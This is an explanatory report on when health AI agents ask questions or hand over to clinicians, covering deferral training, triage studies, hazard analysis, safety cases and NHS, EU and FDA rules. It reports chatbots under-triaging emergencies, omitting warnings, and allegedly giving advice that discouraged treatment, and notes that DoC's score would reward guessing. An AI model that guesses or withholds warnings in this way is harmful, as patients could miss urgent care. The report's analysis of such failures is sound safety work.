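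The method's count of mistakes is hard to minimise directly. Small changes to a network usually leave the count unchanged, which gives no indication of which changes would help. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a substitute that is "consistent", which means roughly that minimising it leads to the best deferral policy if there is enough data and the model is flexible enough. The substitute needs only examples of the expert's decisions, such as a radiologist's readings of chest X-rays.

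Real models have limited flexibility, though. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that minimising several of these substitutes is not guaranteed to find a perfect policy, even when the model could represent one. The paper also covers choosing between several experts. A symptom checker would need to do this when deciding between a nurse, a pharmacist and a doctor, who differ in cost and knowledge.

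All of this work treats human performance as fixed. The hospital study by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that clinicians may miss more treatments after a deferral than when they work alone, so a model trained on their unaided decisions could defer too often. Decisions that clinicians made after taking over from the agent would be better training data, but they would still go out of date as staff changed or gained experience with the agent.

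### Choosing again at every turn

The worked example allowed one question, but an agent can repeat the calculation after each answer. Suppose the first question in the ordinary case fails, and a second would clear up the doubt 3 times in 10. Asking again has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.9, slightly less than the 8 for a handover. If the second question would work only 1 time in 10, the expected loss rises to 8.3 and the agent should hand over. A fixed limit of two questions is a rough substitute for this calculation.

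Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and they change as the conversation goes on. One solution is to have the model rate its confidence before every turn, as in MediQ. Another is to train it on whole conversations and score its decisions. Ge and colleagues did this with DoC, which follows a clinician's conversation with a patient and can't ask questions itself. They first taught the model roughly when to stop waiting, then refined it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries sequences of decisions and training favours the ones with higher scores.

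The score has parts for accuracy, timing and stability. The stability part rewards the model for staying correct after its first diagnosis. A correct first diagnosis earns 1 point for accuracy, a wrong one loses 4.5, and never giving a diagnosis loses 1.5. Correct diagnoses lose up to 2 points for delay, and any diagnosis made in the opening exchanges loses 1 point, to discourage guessing. The table shows the scores for a model that waited until the last turn even though the evidence was sufficient earlier.

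| Decision at the last turn | Timing | Accuracy | Stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0 | −4.5 | −1 | −5.5 |
| No diagnosis | −2 | −1.5 | 0 | −3.5 |

A wrong diagnosis scores −5.5 and staying silent scores −3.5. If the diagnosis has probability p of being correct, giving it has an expected score of −5.5(1 − p), which is better than staying silent whenever p is above about 36%. The agent in the ordinary case needed to be about 96% sure before acting. A low threshold is defensible for DoC because it makes suggestions to clinicians, who can ignore them, but reusing these scores for an agent that advises patients directly would train that agent to guess.

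On average, DoC gave its first diagnosis after 22% of a simulated emergency call and 38.5% of a doctor–patient interview. It was right 76.7% of the time on the calls and 51.2% on the interviews. Claude Opus 5, prompted with the same choice but without special training, was right 82.8% and 53.6% of the time. DoC is far smaller, at 1.7 billion parameters, so the training clearly helped, but a developer with access to a stronger model may not need it.

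Ge and colleagues also forced DoC to name a diagnosis at every point in the emergency calls, to see when it should have waited. The forced diagnosis was wrong at 1,452 of the 3,524 points, and DoC had chosen to wait at only 504 of those (35%). When DoC did wait, it usually had good reason, since the forced diagnosis was wrong 83% of the time. GPT-6 Sol waited at only 23% of the points where its own forced diagnosis was wrong.

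An emergency medical technician reviewed DoC's decisions in all 60 calls and rated 35 as helpful, 5 as neutral and 20 as harmful. In one harmful case, a man with a "sugar problem" was acting strangely. The crew measured his blood sugar at 52, well below normal, and started giving him glucose. DoC deferred at every turn until the end of the call. A fixed rule can easily detect low blood sugar, so a monitor like those used for red flags could have caught the problem when the trained policy didn't.

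In another case, DoC's diagnosis was correct, but the technician still rated it harmful. A patient reported burning up and shivering, a responder remarked on a slight sunburn, and DoC named heat stroke at the fourth utterance. Nobody had yet established how long the patient had been outside, and an infection could have caused the same symptoms. Scoring only the final label would count this lucky guess as a success. The ratings come from one person who already knew the correct diagnoses, so they are more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often it does.

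Waiting helps only if the model uses the added information well. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emergency department triage, in which a nurse grades a patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Six language models received growing portions of nurse–patient conversations, starting with the first four turns, which contain the main complaint. At each stage, the model could choose a grade or wait.

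Most of the models chose a grade after hearing a quarter or a half of the remaining conversation. Three expert clinicians who graded 50 of the same simulated conversations tended to wait longer. The clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943 for agreement with the correct grades, and the best model scored 0.295, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and larger mistakes lower the score more.

Waiting longer before giving a grade wouldn't have helped the models much. In a separate test, Srirag and colleagues had the models give a grade at every stage, and the grades were generally no better at the end than after the first four turns. Deleting the main complaint made a difference, but deleting turns from the middle of the conversation made almost none. The models could find the relevant facts. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list red flags in the later turns, both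 picked out more in urgent cases than in minor ones. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct grade fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are older than the versions of Claude and GPT that Ge and colleagues tested. In the main tests, all six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, although turning it on mostly made the results worse. Models don't always commit to an answer earlier than people. The technician in the DoC study named a first diagnosis after 19% of the call, slightly sooner than DoC did. This may be because the opening of an emergency call often points to one condition, while a triage grade depends on measurements and history that come later.

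If a model can't combine new facts with the main complaint, even a good question is unlikely to clear up the doubt, so the expected-cost rule favours an early handover. The agent could still ask the remaining questions while the patient waits and pass the answers to the nurse, who can make better use of them.

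## What has happened when health agents with these fallbacks met real patients?

Most experiments so far have used exam questions, actors or written cases. Few developers have published results from real patients, and those who have seldom report how many patients with an emergency their agent failed to hand over to a clinician.

### Telephone calls after cataract surgery

Several NHS trusts use an automated voice agent to phone patients after cataract surgery. Aftab, who studied it for the York thesis, calls it Hinata, a pseudonym. It replaces routine follow-up calls by nurses or optometrists, and patients need only an ordinary telephone. After confirming the patient's identity, Hinata asks about five symptoms: eye redness, severe pain, problems with vision, new floaters and flashing lights. These can be signs of an infection or a detached retina.

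Hinata uses the same kind of Rasa pipeline as Aftab's symptom checker, with speech recognition in front. It reads a summary of the answers back to the patient to confirm, then decides whether the patient should return to the hospital for a review, which Aftab calls the safety-check decision. If the program was unsure, or if the call is part of a routine sample, two reviewers compare the transcript with the program's interpretation. They can correct anything the program misread and override its recommendation. If the patient has consented, they can also listen to the recording.

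To find the hazards, Aftab asked what would happen if each flow of information in the system were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. The development team and clinicians then rated each hazard in workshops.

| Hazard | Severity | Listed causes |
|---|---|---|
| Under-referral | Major | Misread intent, wrong or missing detail, wrong input from a supervisor |
| Over-referral | Minor | The same three |
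| Late referral | Major | A supervisor delays the referral |
| Mistaken identity | Major | Wrong or missing detail |

The reviewers are an important protection against a missed symptom, but their mistakes can contribute to three of the four hazards, including late referral, for which they are the only listed cause. Aftab recommends a warning when a supervisor has entered nothing, a form that stays locked until the summary is ready, and a final prompt that shows the symptoms as the program understood them.

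Workshop participants rated all four hazards as unlikely. For under-referral, they reasoned that the language component, the patient's confirmation and the human review would all have to fail on the same call. However, which calls are reviewed depends partly on how confident the program is. For example, a patient might mention "sparks at the edge of my eye" and the program might record, with high confidence, that there are no flashing lights. If the patient doesn't notice the mistake in the summary, a reviewer will see the call only if it is in the routine sample. With a sample of one call in ten, reviewers would not see about nine in ten of these errors.

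The safety requirements allow for some errors of this kind. The language component must recognise at least 90% of statements that report a critical symptom, so a version that recognised exactly 90% would miss 100 in every 1,000. If patients caught four in five of those mistakes when they heard the summary, 20 would go uncorrected.

Aftab interviewed the chief technology officer and two people from the clinical side, one of them a medical director, but no patients. Both sides saw human review as an important safety control. "Ultimately it ends up with a person, right?" said the technology officer, while the medical director wanted rules that trigger a safe fallback whenever a patient's words are ambiguous. Their agreement shows that the service relies heavily on its reviewers, but the interviews don't show how often reviewers catch a mistake. Aftab evaluated the safety analysis, not the results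 of the calls, so the study has no rates of referral or missed complications to compare with the workshop ratings.

### A supervised chat before the appointment

Google's AMIE had much closer supervision when it interviewed patients at a primary care practice in Boston in 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes how patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who was supposed to read the transcript and a summary before the visit. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended the appointment.

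A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The physicians had instructions to stop a chat if they saw any of the following:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by talking to the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to end the session

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but on three occasions they spoke to the patient during the chat or at the end of it. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), however, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

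Because the supervisors stayed silent during most chats, the transcripts are a reasonable record of how AMIE would have behaved alone with these patients. But patients may behave differently when they know a doctor is watching, and might be less inclined to argue with AMIE or test it with something they had read online. The study also can't show what would have happened without the supervisor's debrief after each chat, which was meant to correct errors before the patient acted on them.

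With zero stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. A service with 1,000 similar chats a month could therefore need up to 30 stops a month.

The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Two people still had to drop out during the chat because they wanted to discuss an excluded topic, although their appointment records gave a different reason for the visit. Such patients would regularly use a symptom checker open to the public. No participant needed to go to an emergency department, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would send a real patient there.

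The study had no comparison group of similar patients who went to their appointments without chatting to AMIE first, so nobody can tell whether the chats made the appointments better or worse. The title of Google's announcement of the study's publication, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is therefore stronger than the design supports. Doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared, which is encouraging, but they had no matching group of patients to compare them with.

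Independent physicians found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's treatment plans and those of the patients' own doctors, but they preferred the doctors' plans on cost and practicality. The doctors had examined the patients and could also read AMIE's transcript, so their plans don't show what they would have done without the transcript.

The handover often failed. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript and email it. Little was lost because the patients still saw a doctor, but the delay could have been serious if the transcript had contained the only mention of a weak arm.

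The study is also a rare test, with real patients, of whether uncertainty can identify the cases an agent gets wrong. AMIE kept a running list of possible diagnoses with probabilities, which the researchers tracked from turn to turn. Neither the model's confidence nor its entropy was associated with better accuracy. AMIE became more certain during the conversation to a similar degree whether its final list was right or wrong.

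An entropy limit would therefore have been a poor way to choose which of these patients needed a doctor. The analysis was exploratory, another Gemini model judged which diagnoses were correct, and a weak link between entropy and correctness could easily go unnoticed among 98 patients. But the finding agrees with the results from intensive care, where referring the most uncertain predictions often failed to improve performance on the rest. The problem did no harm in this study because every patient already had an appointment.

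### What other services report

Few services could afford to have a doctor watch every chat. The AMIE paper describes some arrangements with lighter supervision. Therabot's team monitors all of the chatbot's responses and contacts patients after an inappropriate response or an immediate safety concern. Hippocratic AI's agents hand over to nurses but do only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis. Mo falls somewhere between the two, and a doctor has to rate each of its replies. According to the AMIE paper, earlier evaluations of Mo and Therabot also found that clinicians seldom had to intervene.

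The published figures can't be used to rank these services by safety, because they measure different things. The figure for Noora Health is the share of messages flagged as possible emergencies, and the figure for CLARITY is the share of cases classed as urgent. For CataractBot, it is the share of questions that went to a backup doctor, which mainly reflects how slowly the first doctor replied.

Even within one service, a low escalation rate could mean that few patients were in danger or that the agent missed the ones who were. To find out, someone has to check what happened to the patients the agent didn't escalate. The AMIE study reviewed medical records eight weeks after each appointment to establish the final diagnosis, and the same method could reveal emergencies that a symptom checker had missed. CLARITY's pilot included no such follow-up.

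Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which Cotte and colleagues found that an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. These outcomes are closer to what matters than an escalation rate, but an average improvement could still hide a few patients who felt reassured when they should have gone to hospital.

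### When advice is the only handover

Many people now take their symptoms to a general chatbot instead of a service with clinicians on call. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. If such a chatbot tells someone to go to hospital and they stay at home, no clinician will know to call and check.

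The best-known test of this advice is Ramaswamy and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* quotes the lead author as saying that it did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions but struggled with less obvious ones.

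The 52% comes from only four cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* points out that these were the only ones of the 60 with "emergency department now" as the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. The strokes and allergic reactions don't count towards the 52%. Of the 33 under-triaged responses, 28 were about asthma and five about ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health clearly had a problem with that asthma attack, but the figure doesn't mean it would miss half of all emergencies.

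How the patient describes the problem also affects the advice. The odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the message played down the symptoms, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. For example, a 10% chance of less urgent advice would rise to about 57%. People who aren't sure whether to bother a doctor often play down their symptoms, so this weakness could affect the patients who most need a firm answer.

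Researchers examining the 52% figure also ran the 60 cases through six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

| Message | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original wording without the exam instructions | Free text | 35% |
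| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Single letter | 21% |

The models seemed to do worst when they could answer in their own words, but much of this comes from the scoring. The scale had no option between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Graders who had to ignore the conditional part often scored this as 24–48 hours.

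The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The researchers can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how they scored it, because each format produced new answers. Their results are a good reason to distrust any single under-triage rate, even a low one. For example, the 5.5% that Weilnhammer and colleagues found for psychiatric emergencies came from chatbots whose instructions defined the levels of urgency, and ordinary users don't provide those definitions.

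About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. This is sensible for the first turn of a conversation. A physician reviewed 23 of the answers, most of them chosen because they were hard to grade, and rated 20 as safe. But to follow an answer that depends on a glucose reading, the patient has to own a meter, use it correctly, understand the result and act on it. Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to use correct suggestions from a chatbot, even in an experiment where they weren't ill.

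A nurse on the telephone could wait for the reading or call back an hour later. To measure how well a chatbot does this without a nurse, researchers would need to let it ask its questions and then give it prepared answers. The six-model comparison calls this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from its own work.

In July 2026, a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice discouraged him from seeking treatment and that he nearly died after a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). In October, the family of a Seattle woman sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. She died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication, and her family alleges that the AI gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. Tanatarova describes a draft bill in Utah that would establish who can be held liable when medical AI errors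 harm patients.

### The harm in what an answer leaves out

An answer can also be unsafe because it leaves something out. Draelos and colleagues gave 222 patient questions to four models that are now old, and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model (summarised in *No-Harm-Jury*, 2026). Researchers need a list of what a good answer should contain before they can measure how much of the danger comes from omissions.

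Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, made such lists for 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a range of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was an error of commission. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

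In their simplified example of a urinary infection, a good plan includes a urine test, a suitable antibiotic, and advice on when to come back. A reply that only names the right antibiotic contains no errors, but a patient whose infection spreads to the kidneys would not know to return.

Depending on the model, following the advice as a complete plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst model. But a patient without a chatbot might have called a doctor, so doing nothing isn't always the realistic alternative.

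The share of omissions probably overstates how much the models would leave out in a conversation. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and the models couldn't add to their answers in a second reply. Asking the general models for a complete answer improved their scores. The questions also came from doctors who had already examined the patient and wanted specialist advice, so the percentages can't be applied directly to people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms.

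Still, many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which is how a chatbot with no clinician behind it hands a patient over. If the reply to someone with a dead arm leaves out "call an ambulance if it suddenly becomes weak", the chatbot has failed to hand over, even if the rest of the reply is accurate.

Most of the safety monitors described earlier would have difficulty catching this type of error. A classifier that looks for dangerous statements will find none, and a model can be highly confident in every sentence it has written. A developer could instead have clinicians list the warnings required in replies about each complaint, then program the agent to hold back any draft that lacks one. This would work best for common complaints, because clinicians have to write each list.

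A second model may also help. When Wu and colleagues had models review each other's answers, teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work. This supports the idea that a monitor should not miss the same errors as the agent. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

Adding a doctor helps less than one might hope. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those using conventional resources, but they often left out the model's good recommendations. Had they included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's answers. The physicians exchanged, on average, fewer than two rounds of messages with the model. A clinician who takes over from an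 agent may interact with it just as briefly, so the agent should start the handover with any warning the patient still needs to hear.

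## How can a developer show that the fallbacks are safe enough?

Developers cannot test every sentence a patient might type, so safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aftab did both for the insulin-dose prototype, an example simple enough to trace from a misread number to the final safety argument.

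### From a misread weight to a safety requirement

The prototype asks a woman with gestational diabetes (diabetes that develops in pregnancy) for her weight and trimester. Its daily insulin dose rises from 0.7 units per kilogram of body weight in the first trimester to 0.9 in the third.

Aftab drew the conversation as a sequence of messages and applied a list of guidewords, such as "no", "less" and "other than", to each one. This is a version of HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method that began in the chemical industry. When the woman gives her weight, "less" could mean that the program loses a digit, and "other than" could mean that the number is in a different unit. Aftab then recorded the cause, consequence and severity of each deviation. The table shows four of these deviations.

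| Guideword | What goes wrong | Hazard | Severity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other than | The program reads pounds as kilograms | Wrong dose | Catastrophic | Ask for kilograms, or train the program to convert |
| Less | The program reads 70 as 7 | Wrong dose | Major | Ask the woman to confirm the number |
| As well as | The program takes an extra remark, such as "tired", for a new request | No dose | Major | Finish the dose questions first |
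| No | The program fails to calculate a dose | No dose | Major | Test the program's logic, including timeouts |

Suppose a woman in her third trimester weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms). Her insulin dose should be 68 × 0.9 = 61 units. If the program reads the pounds as kilograms, it calculates 150 × 0.9 = 135 units, more than twice as much, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar. A nurse would probably question that number, but the program would repeat the mistake for every woman whose weight it misread this way.

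Aftab traces the error to training data that contains no weights in pounds. Two of the resulting safety requirements concern the conversation. The agent must state which unit to use, and it must read back the weight and trimester and get a "yes" before it calculates anything.

Aftab recommends that the program ignore extra remarks or set them aside until it has the weight and trimester. That works for "tired", but a woman who writes "68 kilos, and I can't stop shaking" may already have low blood sugar, which a dose of insulin would make worse. A red-flag rule should check the whole message before the program sets any of it aside.

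### Which checks would catch the wrong unit?

An entropy limit may well let this error through. "I weigh 150" is clearly a statement about weight, so the intent classifier should give it low entropy. The program has also read the number correctly, and the classifier's entropy doesn't measure doubt about the unit. Aftab describes uncertainty management as a final defence against plausible but incorrect values, but the unit error seems a poor example to give of this.

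A range check rejects any weight outside set limits, however confident the model is. It would catch a weight of 7 kilograms. A weight given in pounds is harder to catch, because some pregnant women do weigh 150 kilograms. An upper limit of 120 kilograms would stop this woman's 150 but accept 115 from a woman who weighs 115 pounds (52 kilograms), and she would get 104 units instead of 47. The same limit would reject the correct weight of every woman over 120 kilograms, and gestational diabetes is more common in heavier women. Comparing the number with the weight in her antenatal record would work better, since a woman's weight doesn't double between appointments.

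A confirmation prompt can also catch the error if it states the unit. If the agent asks "Your weight is 150. Is that right?", she can truthfully say yes. The mistake is hard to miss if the agent asks "You weigh 150 kilograms (331 pounds). Is that right?"

Confirmation also covers errors that a range check can't detect. If the program mistakes the third trimester for the first, it calculates 48 units instead of 61, and both the weight and the trimester look valid.

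### Withholding the dose is also a hazard

All these checks hold back a dose until someone resolves the problem. This prevents a wrong dose, but it can leave the woman with no dose, which is the other hazard in Aftab's log. If the range check holds back her dose at ten at night and nobody is available to help, her blood sugar may rise because she doesn't know how much insulin to take.

Aftab links the requirement to manage uncertainty only to the wrong-dose hazard. The argument about missing doses covers derailed conversations and software faults, but not a monitor that blocks too much. A developer could therefore meet the uncertainty requirement with a monitor that turned away half the women, without violating anything in the safety case.

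The NHS risk matrix that Aftab used can show this trade-off. It combines severity and likelihood into a score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 means the developer must eliminate or control the risk, while a 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. Aftab rated only severity for this prototype because there was little information about likelihood, so the likelihoods below are invented.

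| | Wrong dose (catastrophic) | No dose (major) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Low likelihood, score 4 | Low likelihood, score 3 |
| Strict monitor, nobody on call | Very low likelihood, score 3 | High likelihood, score 4 |
| Strict monitor, nurse on call | Very low likelihood, score 3 | Low likelihood, score 3 |

If no nurse answers, the strict monitor only moves the 4 from one hazard to the other. The safety case therefore needs evidence both that the monitor blocks the right messages and that a nurse will answer.

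### What the safety case leaves open

Aftab set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The main claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for calculating a daily insulin dose. This claim applies only to women with gestational diabetes who use the agent by text. It branches into a claim for each hazard, and those branch into a claim for each safety requirement.

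One of these claims is that the program extracts weights and trimesters accurately, and the evidence for it is a test report. The program needs an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 95%. If both were exactly 95%, one in 20 extracted values would be wrong. The argument therefore relies heavily on women noticing errors at the confirmation prompt, but Aftab sets no target for how many they should notice.

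Aftab cites a test report showing that the program's range check rejects implausible values, but the list of requirements does not explicitly include such a check. A developer who worked from the list alone might not build one.

Aftab marks the claim that the prototype manages uncertainty as "undeveloped" because the prototype doesn't measure its uncertainty. A confident misreading could still get past the other checks. This format lets a hospital deciding whether to use the agent see which part of the argument has no evidence, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

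### Testing with simulated patients

A hazard analysis can also supply the test cases. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) uses one to build an automated test for agents that take a patient's medical history. It lists 17 kinds of patient input, 28 behaviours that the agent should show, and 40 hazardous scenarios. For example, when a patient's sentence is unclear or unfinished, the agent should ask what the patient meant. The hazard is that it acts as if it had understood.

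In the test, the agent interviews a simulated patient played by the language model Llama 3.3. The patient follows a script, which might include mentioning a red-flag symptom halfway through. A judge, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares the transcript with the expected behaviours and gives it a pass or a fail.

To check the judge, Lim and colleagues had another model write 80 safe transcripts and then rewrite each one twice with a hazard added. Ten clinicians read 24 transcripts each.

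| | Clinicians | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous transcripts identified | 95% | 99.9% |
| Safe transcripts passed | 84% | 84% |

The judge did at least as well as the clinicians at finding the planted hazards. However, a hazard that a model inserts on request may be easier to spot than one that arises naturally. Only one clinician read each transcript, so the study didn't measure how often clinicians agree with each other.

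The judge wrongly failed 16% of the safe transcripts, which would matter more in live use. If 50 of 1,000 real conversations were hazardous, the judge would flag nearly all 50, along with about 150 safe ones.

Lim and colleagues also asked 13 members of the public to compare simulated patients with real ones, without telling them which was which. In three of the four pairs, most people thought the simulated patient was more realistic. But the experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that a convincing simulated patient isn't necessarily a good stand-in for a real one.

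The researchers then ran 2,100 conversations with five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64% and GPT-4o 61%, while two Llama 3 models passed 47% and 20%. The table shows the three best models' pass rates in four scenarios that are relevant to fallbacks. Each figure in the table comes from 30 conversations, so small differences mean little.

| Scenario | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
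|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports a red flag that the agent should know about | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Patient reports an emergency unrelated to the agent's task | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Patient corrects the summary to something more worrying | 80% | 57% | 57% |
| Patient is unsure about a symptom or hasn't answered | 87% | 83% | 50% |

The results for corrections are a warning about confirmation prompts, which help only if the agent accepts the patient's correction.

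In the emergency tests, the judge could fail an agent for overlooking a red flag, but also for giving emergency advice that wasn't in its instructions, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance. The results therefore don't mean that the models overlooked 70% or more of the red flags. The pass rate combines doing too little with doing too much, which have very different consequences for a patient.

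Some of the failures may also be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly failed 16% of safe conversations here too, Gemini's true overall pass rate would be about 82% (0.69 ÷ 0.84). The same correction would raise its 30% pass rate for red flags to only 36%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own conversations, which may have helped it come first.

These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but a developer could run the same test on a new agent. Adding results for unclear sentences would be useful, because the published breakdown by scenario doesn't include them.

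### Five things to measure

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025) divides evaluation methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by other models. Fallbacks need a mixture of these, because a simulation can run thousands of conversations overnight but can't show whether the nurse on duty will answer the phone.

| Measure | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
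|---|---|---|
| Missed triggers | Cases that needed a fallback but didn't get one | Counting only the misses that somebody reported |
| Needless triggers | Cases that the agent stopped but could have handled | Reporting only an average, which can hide a group that the agent often turns away |
| Success after asking | Questions that led to a correct interpretation | Treating lower entropy as success |
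| Time to a human | Minutes from the trigger until a named clinician accepts the case | Leaving out cases that nobody accepted |
| Outcome after handover | Patients who received the right care in time | Assuming that clinicians decide as well as they do without the agent |

A developer should also combine the measures, because the overall result can be mediocre even when each separate result is good. Suppose the agent hands over 90% of emergencies, clinicians accept 90% of those in time, and make the right decision in 90% of the cases they accept. Only about 73% of emergencies then succeed at all three steps (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

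Missed triggers are the hardest to measure, because emergencies are rare. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n emergencies is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/m. To show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a developer therefore needs about 300 emergencies without a single miss. If the agent misses one, the developer needs about 470 in total.

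If one user in 100 has an emergency, a service would need about 30,000 users to see 300 emergencies. Following up every user would be expensive, so a developer might check a random sample of those whom the agent didn't hand over. But even if a sample of 3,000 contained no missed emergencies, the true rate among these users could still be 0.1%, which would be about 30 people in the whole service, or one in ten of its emergencies. Planted test cases can supply some of the missing evidence if some are as vague as real patients' messages.

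### What the rules require in December 2026

In England, two NHS standards require much of the work described above. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents manufacturers use to show compliance: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the product, such as a hospital, to do its own risk assessment and check that the manufacturer has met DCB0129.

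The standards set out a process, but the developer has to justify details such as an entropy limit or the longest acceptable wait for a nurse. The current versions date from 2018. Focus groups told NHS England that the standards had important gaps, including in AI governance, and that monitoring after launch needed to be stronger.

The standards' legal force is unclear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that following them is legally required. The review describes a weaker duty, under which health bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

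DCB0160 also assumes that an organisation has deployed the agent. When someone at home asks a general chatbot about a numb arm, no hospital is responsible for assessing the risk.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, override its output and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't specifically require an uncertain agent to call a clinician or set a time limit for the clinician's response, but a developer would struggle to show that oversight is effective if an alert can go unread for three hours.

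These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone use, while medical devices that need an outside assessment generally fall under the later date. The European Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

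In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it makes recommendations to health professionals (FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). An agent that advises patients can't use this exemption. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still cover device software for patients and caregivers. The FDA has no general rule on when such an agent must ask a question or hand over to a clinician.

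UpDoc, a product that resembles Aftab's prototype, has already been through this process. It gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin, based on their clinician's plan. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and the law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company calls it the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models. According to the consultancy Innolitics, fixed algorithms calculate the insulin instructions from parameters the clinician has set. That alone wouldn't prevent a unit error, since Aftab's prototype also used fixed arithmetic. But UpDoc can connect to a glucose monitor by Bluetooth, so the patient doesn't have to type every reading into a chat.

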